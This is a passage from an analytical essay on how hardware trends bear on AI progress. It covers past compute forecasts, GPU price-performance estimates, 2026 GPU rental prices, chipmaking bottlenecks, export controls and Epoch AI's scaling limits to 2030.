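Moravec's window of a single decade was therefore too narrow for a forecast 25 years ahead, and he was somewhat lucky that it held. Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024 was also too narrow, because it allows for two doubling times but not for surprises. Kurzweil's twentyfold miss over 18 years is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. The doubling time also lengthened when his formula required it to shorten, which is stronger evidence against the formula.

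The model assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is a serious weakness. It would not have specifically predicted that power consumption was about to limit clock speeds. Databases like these also tend to contain technologies that improved for long enough to be worth recording, which makes progress look more dependable than it is.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power widens the range of forecast dates even more than uncertainty about the trend. Each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling. Carlsmith's mechanistic range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, therefore spreads the date over 20 years.

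### A hardware date is not an AI date

By 2015, hardware that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could be rented for about $3 an hour, according to AI Impacts figures that Muehlhauser reports. That was less than half the US minimum wage, but no program could yet use the hardware to do an ordinary person's job.

Muehlhauser gave very little weight to AI forecasts based on hardware trends. Better programs can make up for slower machines and vice versa, so there is no single speed at which human-level AI becomes possible. Most of the AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the main bottleneck. He pointed out that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and builds a home in the wild. Forecasters often add years for the difficulty of software, but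 every such allowance he had seen seemed to be a guess.

The hardware extrapolations agreed quite well with surveys of AI experts, whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. But many of those experts had probably read Moravec or Kurzweil, so the surveys were not independent confirmation.

Bostrom made separate forecasts for hardware and software. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods for programmers to imitate them, and in 2008 he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. His paper shows that hardware was much easier to predict than software. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he expected researchers to need methods closer to the brain's, but they later used backpropagation to train AlexNet and large language models.

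Cotra also changed her forecast mostly for reasons other than hardware. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her main reasons were that AI might be transformative by automating AI research, and that systems might learn long tasks from training on short ones.

Kurzweil expected the software about ten years after the hardware, so he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. He argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but AI Impacts objects that he did not show how long it would take to catch up with the hardware. The $1,000 computer he forecast is still far from 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the 16-month doubling time he now reports, it would reach that speed in about 2030, after his date for the Turing test, although he expected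 the hardware to come first.

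## How much of AI's growth came from cheaper computing?

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as the brain. AI companies spent far more than $1,000 rather than wait for prices to fall that far. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about a billion times as much computation to train as AlexNet did in 2012. The chips that trained Grok 4 provided only about ten times as much computing speed per dollar as those that trained AlexNet.

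### How fast computing gets cheaper

The economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the era of calculation by hand, depending on the measure, and that the trend changed sharply around the Second World War.

Estimates of the recent trend disagree. In 2022 Epoch AI measured the price-performance of 470 GPUs and compared its results with earlier studies of ordinary processors, including a 2001 paper by Nordhaus. In 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis based on the AI chips that customers had bought.

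| Estimate | What a dollar buys | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Instructions per second | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Instructions per second | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOP/s | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022: all GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022: GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022: best value in each month | 32-bit FLOP/s | 3 years |
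| Epoch AI, 2026: AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 years |

The 2022 figure for machine learning is based on only 26 GPUs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had started buying better GPUs, which would make the trend look faster even if GPUs were improving at the usual rate. It considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate.

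The 2026 analysis found that price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year, but unevenly. It rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data cover only twelve quarters and one change of chip generation, so the estimate depends a lot on how one fits the trend. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

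### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about number formats. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis counts bit-operations, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore leaves a chip's total unchanged, but circuits that are especially good at short numbers do raise it.

By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025, a version of Blackwell Ultra, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. It costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. The chips' speeds in particular formats give very different results:

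| What counts as performance | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 7-fold | 1.3-fold | 22 years |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 120-fold | 22-fold | 2 years |
| Bit-operations, as Epoch AI counts them | 200-fold | 37-fold | 1.7 years |

The 200-fold figure seems to come from the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic. A scientist who needed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and bought Nvidia's main data-centre chips would have gained almost no extra performance per dollar over nine years.

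The studies also use different kinds of prices. Gaming cards, which make up much of the 2022 data, have published launch prices. Most AI accelerators have no list price, so for the 2026 analysis Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. It put the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price of their chips. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's GB300 offers only 2.3 times as much at its selling price, but Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75 per cent suggests that a GB300 costs roughly a quarter of that price to make. If it were priced at that cost, it would offer more performance per dollar than the TPU.

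Regulation affects prices too. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits, and it offers less than a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Customers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. (The H20 is better than this suggests, because Epoch AI's measure leaves out memory speed.)

Finally, the 2022 study counted every model of GPU once, however many people bought it. The 2026 analysis weights each chip by the money spent on it, so a new chip affects the average only as customers buy it. This explains the spurts, and why the average dollar in late 2025 bought about 40 per cent as much performance as a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e.

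### From two gaming cards to 200,000 accelerators

The computation used to train a system is the product of four quantities:

spending on chips × peak operations per second per dollar × training time in seconds × share of peak speed achieved.

AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which each cost about $500 and could do 1.58 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates the total computation at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the cards averaged about 31 per cent of their peak speed over the five to six days of training.

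The details are less certain for Grok 4. xAI said it used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Suppose they were all H100s at $30,000 each, doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3. The cluster would need about 73 days to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates.

The four quantities multiply, so it is natural to compare their contributions using base-10 logarithms, which add. A tenfold increase counts as one unit and a billionfold increase as nine.

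| | AlexNet | Grok 4 | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | $1,000 | $6 billion | 6 million-fold | 75% |
| Operations per second per dollar | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 10-fold | 11% |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 73 days | 13-fold | 12% |
| Share of peak speed | 31% | 40% | 1.3-fold | 1% |
| Total operations | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion-fold | 100% |

The split between spending and training time is partly guesswork. If xAI used half as many chips on average, it spent half as much on them and trained for twice as long. The share due to price-performance would stay the same, because it depends only on the two chips' speeds and prices and on the total increase in computation.

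That share depends on which prices and speeds one compares. Adjusting for inflation raises the improvement in price-performance to about 15-fold, or 13 per cent of the growth. If xAI had done all the training with 8-bit numbers, the improvement would be about 20-fold before adjusting for inflation, or 15 per cent of the growth. With 32-bit numbers, a dollar spent on an H100 buys about 30 per cent less speed than a dollar spent on a GTX 580 did. Tensor cores and shorter numbers therefore account for the entire gain in this comparison.

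Comparing one gaming card with another gives a larger gain. The $999 RTX 5080 offers about 70 times as many 16-bit operations per second per dollar as the GTX 580 offered at 32 bits, which would account for 21 per cent of the growth. xAI could not simply have bought gaming cards, because they have less memory and lack the fast connections that large training runs need. But the difference in gains also reflects how much more Nvidia can charge AI companies than gamers.

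Epoch AI's sales data support the same conclusion. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion to $60 billion in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the total computing power sold each quarter rose 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounted for a quarter of that growth and higher spending for the rest.

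Better chips still mattered, even though they account for a small share of the growth. Matching the peak speed of 200,000 H100s would take about 125 million GTX 580s, which would cost $63 billion and draw about 31 gigawatts, compared with 140 megawatts for the H100s. Even a company willing to pay ten times as much for chips would have struggled to find over 200 times as much electricity.

### The budget did not stay fixed

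A billionfold increase in computing takes 30 doublings. If AlexNet's creators had kept to a budget of $1,000 and a week of training, and relied only on cheaper chips, they would have had to wait 51 years at Epoch AI's 2026 rate (until 2063) or 75 years at its 2022 rate (until 2087) to train Grok 4. xAI trained it in 2025 because it was willing to spend millions of times as much.

Forecasters in the 1990s could not have predicted this spending from the trend in computing prices. Moravec argued that nobody would pay supercomputer prices to imitate one person. That holds for a machine that replaces a single worker, but a company can train a model once and run copies for all its customers. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, or $49 per person if ten million people use it. Moravec expected factory computers to train his robots' programs. At a thousand times his price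 for one robot's brain, they would have cost about $1 million, and xAI's cluster cost several thousand times that.

Total spending has grown even further. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and were expected to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. This money also pays for buildings, power equipment and the chips that run models for customers, so it isn't comparable with the cost of one training run.

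Much of the money spent on AI computing is now borrowed. The largest cloud companies sold $159 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, and Alphabet raised a record $85 billion by selling new shares. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in one quarter and ended it with negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion.

Spending can't keep growing like this for long. Another tenfold increase would bring the five companies' spending to $7.5 trillion a year, about a quarter of the American economy. Another six-million-fold increase in the cost of a training cluster would bring that cost to hundreds of times the world's annual output. Cheaper computing will therefore have to supply a larger share of future growth in training compute, or that growth will slow.

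### Rents rose in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Until late 2025, renting an H100 kept getting cheaper. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Most people in the industry expected rents to fall further as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became available.

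SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the typical one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand had jumped, particularly for coding agents, video and image generation, and models that anyone can download and run. By March, customers could hardly find an H100 to rent for any length of time, and some who already had them sublet part of their capacity.

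Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. As a result, some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new data centres, which kept chips off the rental market.

Several firms track GPU rental prices, including Silicon Data, Ornn and Liquid Compute. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports Silicon Data's figures up to August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases up to October that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* uses figures from Liquid Compute.

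| Compiled by | Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | Just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn | H100 | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |
| Ornn | B200 | January to October 2026 | Up 120% |
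| Ornn | H200 | January to October 2026 | Up 160% |
| Liquid Compute | B300 | November 2025 to October 2026 | $4.55 to $7.72 |
| Liquid Compute | B300 | End of October to late November 2026 | $7.72 to $7.19 |

Data from Silicon Data and Ornn both show that rents rose, but by different amounts. Silicon Data's B200 figures imply an increase of at most about 16 per cent by August, while Ornn's more than doubled by October. Either most of the increase came in the autumn or the two firms track different parts of the market. Large customers usually negotiate contracts privately, so public price data cover only a small part of the market.

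### The reversal in November

On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises its evidence. Server sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. An executive whose company runs AI models for customers said rents on some multi-year contracts for the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Another had signed contracts for Blackwell chips at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

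The indexes fell much less than this. Ornn's rate for renting a B200 without a contract dropped by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a slight recovery after a similar fall. Liquid Compute's figure for the B300 was still 58 per cent higher in late November than a year earlier. Prices in individual deals may change before an index does, but people who have just negotiated a large discount are the most likely to talk about it.

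Part of the excess came from a change in US law. The government had tightened its export rules and announced that it would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Data centres in Asia that had planned to rent to those companies were looking for American customers instead, according to The Business Times. This lowered the price of renting chips in the United States, though the chips themselves had not improved.

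Some AI companies had also rented more computing capacity than they needed. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that start-ups were quietly trying to pass on spare capacity. But rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a Chinese-language article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. That suggests a poor distribution of chips among companies more than a lack of demand. The indexes rely mostly on specialist cloud companies, though, and could miss a fall in demand at Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

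### What computation costs, and what people pay for it

The rent for an H100 that was already in a data centre rose by 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand increased. The chip's speed and the amount its owner had paid for it stayed the same.

The owner's costs give a rough idea of how much of a rent reflects the hardware. Spreading $30,000 over five years of continuous use comes to $0.68 an hour, and electricity adds about $0.07 by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Servers, networking, buildings, staff and idle time cost extra, but these costs probably don't change much from month to month.

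Borrowing costs can change quickly. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded about 10 per cent in the summer of 2026 and almost 18 per cent by 25 November, according to Kiplinger and Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that borrows $30,000 for a chip and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays $0.90 an hour at 10 per cent interest and $1.10 at 18 per cent, which makes the chip about a fifth more expensive to own.

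Memory prices are harder to classify. A fivefold rise in the price of memory is a real increase in costs for a server maker, but it is mostly profit for the memory manufacturer, since making the same chip takes about as much silicon and work as it did a year earlier. High prices may persist for years if factories take that long to build, but they don't mean the technology has got worse.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek account of a report by Axios, says token prices had fallen sharply by November even though H100 rents had risen over the year. It attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Token prices are no better than rents as a measure of what computation costs to produce, because a token can get cheaper when a model needs fewer operations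 to produce it or when the seller accepts a smaller profit.

The rise in H100 rental prices between October 2025 and March 2026 cancelled about ten months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, before most of the increases in server and memory prices, so that rate may not have held for buyers of new chips in 2026 either.

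## Does advanced AI depend on any single kind of hardware?

Prices rose quickly in 2026 partly because a handful of companies make the essential parts of nearly every AI accelerator. The programs that run on accelerators can also run on many other kinds of hardware. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers and a series of arithmetic steps, and any computer that can store the numbers and do the steps will give nearly the same answers. Bostrom accordingly left the hardware open when he defined superintelligence, allowing for a digital computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue.

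Hardware still determines how long the work takes. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token. A 1997 personal computer doing 100 million operations per second would take 23 minutes per token, if it had enough memory. Training Grok 4 on the same computer would take about 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Many slow computers could share the work, but only if they could exchange data fast enough.

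### The argument from many routes

Bostrom expected computing to keep growing because engineers had several hardware routes to pursue and needed only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent. With seven such routes, the chance of at least one success is 92 per cent.

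The result changes if the routes share a requirement, such as access to the most advanced chip factories. In the second and third rows below, each route still has a 30 per cent chance of working overall, but none can work unless the requirement is met.

| Relationship between the three routes | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Independent | 66% |
| Common requirement with a 60% chance | 53% |
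| Common requirement with a 40% chance | 39% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |

Adding more routes could never raise the second figure above 60 per cent or the third above 40.

Most of the real routes share requirements. Lightmatter's optical processor relies on ordinary transistors, IBM's analog chip and Intel's brain-like chips are made of silicon, and engineers pattern carbon nanotube processors with lithography. A war or an earthquake that closed Taiwan's chip factories would set back several routes at once.

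Superconducting and optical computers have struggled largely because silicon kept improving while engineers developed them. If silicon stalled, its competitors would have a fixed level of performance to beat and probably more investors. This makes it more likely that some route eventually works, but that could still take many years.

### Who can make an accelerator

The supply chain for a leading accelerator has the fewest suppliers at its earliest stage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines produce EUV light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, then focus the light with mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

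| Step | Who can do it | Limits on supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | One supplier |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Chiefly TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | 3 nm and 2 nm capacity short in 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | Chiefly TSMC, with Intel competing | Short throughout 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory likely to stay tight through 2027 |
| Electric power | Many companies | Years of waiting for grid connections |

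TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include older and simpler chips, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. TSMC makes the main AI accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that every leading AI chip runs through TSMC's factories, but Huawei relies largely on SMIC.

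After making the processors, TSMC has to join them to their memory. Its method, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, TSMC was considering raising the price of CoWoS by up to 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Industry estimates put CoWoS capacity at more than 106,000 wafers a month, about seven times the level of late 2023, with a target of 227,000 for 2027.

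An accelerator needs all of these parts, so adding capacity at one step achieves little if another step can't keep up. Testing has also become slower. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and that Rubin may take up to seven times as long.

SK Hynix, which is based in South Korea like Samsung, sold more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supplies to remain tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express.

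Money can't relieve these shortages quickly. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and had nearly 25 construction projects under way. But a 3 nm factory TSMC announced in October will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028.

### Switching between chips

AI companies can choose between several accelerator designs. Google says it trained Gemini 2.0 entirely on its own TPUs. Apple, which had no comparable chip, trained its 2024 server language model on 8,192 Google TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs for its Claude models. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips.

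Alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs supply a substantial amount of computing power. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Together they had the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

Switching to a different kind of chip takes engineers' time and introduces new faults. The mathematics of a model stays the same, but engineers have to rewrite the code that divides the model among chips and moves data through their memory. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a configuration error on its TPU servers had made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A separate fault in the TPU's compiler, which translates programs for the chip, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the candidates. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to resolve these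 problems.

Huawei's Ascend chips have been harder to adopt. Huawei got 30 per cent of their theoretical peak speed when training Pangu Ultra MoE, compared with Meta's 40 per cent on H100s, although Meta's model had a different design. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the model.

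Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's doesn't avoid the shortages at TSMC. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon obtained more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2026, but Nvidia and Apple still dominated the supply. All the accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies. The industry could therefore cope with losing any one chip designer more easily than with losing TSMC.

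### What export controls have shown

US export controls are close to an experiment on how much AI depends on the best hardware. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other GPUs less than half as fast. In October 2023 the government banned sales of the H800 to China too. ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China, and in December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to the country.

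DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers and set aside part of each chip to manage communication, which made up for some of the H800's slower links. The final run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many as Meta's largest Llama 3 model used, but V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

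Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or only 2.6-fold in seven months. Yet Meta used eight times as many GPUs for Llama 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. On this reading, hardware limits matter fairly little, because good engineers can make up most of the difference.

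The controls could also have caused this lag. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Chinese laboratories could also learn from American research and train their models on the answers of American ones, which takes much less computing than discovering what works. If every laboratory had been short of chips, there might have been less to copy.

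Neither interpretation is certain, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese laboratories would have been without the controls. They were behind before the controls began. Huawei's PanGu-α, one of the first Chinese language models as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, appeared in April 2021, about eleven months after GPT-3. Chinese companies could also still use advanced chips under the controls. They bought H800s while they could, rented chips abroad and obtained others through smugglers. The restrictions on remote access that the US government announced in 2026 could provide a better test.

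The evidence is clearer in chipmaking, where Chinese manufacturers have not found a full substitute for EUV. SMIC has made 7 nm chips without it by printing patterns in several passes with older machines, but this is slow and wasteful, and SMIC remains years behind TSMC. China's three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They had greatly expanded production of older kinds of chip, while most of the new demand was for advanced ones. Chinese laboratories have, however, found ways to train good models with fewer chips.

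### Can training keep growing until 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. This would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
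|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 GPUs that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

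Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times as many as the largest known training set. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data would support about 900 times the computation. Images and video might triple the supply. Epoch AI left out text written by AI models, which could add much more.

Delays matter because the steps of a training run have to happen in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and then updates its weights. Every layer has to wait for the one before it, however many chips share the work. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more per step. If data centres across the United States trained a model together, light would take about 110 milliseconds to make the two round trips needed for each update. A 300-day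 run could therefore include about 240 million updates, which Epoch AI thought would be enough for 6 × 10³¹ operations.

By 2026, training compute had grown roughly as forecast. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4, released in March 2023, gives 5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, used that much. No larger run is publicly known, but companies now disclose so little that this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

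The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each of the two largest sites today has roughly the computing power of a million H100s, and could do about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 300 days, using 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed. The forecast run needs ten times as many operations, and at the recent pace of growth the largest site would be powerful enough for it in about two years.

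Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grow fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips needed for each run rises by 60 per cent a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of all AI computing power in 2025, so they had some room to expand. Starting from 25 per cent, they would need all of it within three years if the rest of their work grew as fast as their training.

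Epoch AI had expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. The shortages reported in 2026 suggest that chips became a constraint at least as early as power. Epoch AI also thought wafer supply was unlikely to be the main problem, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. But by mid-2026, chips for AI servers and Apple's phones had filled TSMC's 3 and 5 nm production lines.

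Money may run short first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) judged that the trends could continue, but named investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. It estimates that without such success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

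### If silicon stopped improving now

Even if no chip ever became faster, cheaper or more efficient than the H100, ten million H100s could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 300 days. They would cost $260 billion at the 2025 price of $26,000 each, about a third of what the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would need 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

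This overstates the difficulty, since Blackwell and Rubin chips are already better than the H100. Designers could also improve accelerators without smaller transistors, and competition could reduce Nvidia's large profit margin. Better training methods could reduce the number of operations needed. A stall would also give Samsung, Intel and SMIC time to catch up with TSMC, so more companies could make leading chips.

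Growth would become very expensive soon afterwards. With the same chips and run length, ten times as many operations would cost $2.6 trillion and need 170 gigawatts, more than a third of the average power the United States generated in 2023. If chip technology stopped improving, training compute could therefore keep growing for several more years, but probably not for another decade at anything like the recent rate.

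Losing TSMC's factories would have a much faster effect. If the total computing power sold to date grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of it was sold in the past year. AI companies could keep using the chips they had, but within months the total would almost stop growing.

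## Did AI's past progress wait for faster machines?

Nobody has tested how much AI would slow down if the supply of chips were cut off, but Moravec thought something similar had already happened. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, while AI researchers kept using machines that ran at about 1 MIPS, and their programs improved very little.

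### Thirty years at one MIPS

AI's computers stayed slow because researchers had less and less to spend on each one. American defence money paid for supercomputers in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, but this funding shrank as early programs disappointed and again after the Vietnam War. By the 1980s, more research groups were sharing what was left. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives rough prices for the machines, and Moravec's essay on the brain gives their speeds.

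| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million | Under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Basic personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to spend any less on computers, so further improvements gave them faster machines rather than cheaper ones. The power available to each AI program then doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

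AI programs improved over the same years. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) reports that in 1980 Stanford's robot cart took five hours to find its way across 30 metres. In the 1990s robot vehicles drove across whole countries, mostly unaided. Programs that read printed text began to work well when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 Sphinx II, a speech program from Carnegie Mellon University, recognised several thousand words from any English speaker, using about 115 MIPS.

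The timing fits Moravec's view, but other things had changed besides the hardware. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers. Someone with the same computer in 1965 would have had neither the recordings nor the statistical methods for learning from them.

### McCarthy's two-day test

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) made an early argument that slow machines were holding AI back. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. Stanford's PDP-10 would have taken 160 seconds to do one of these operations, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He wrote that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

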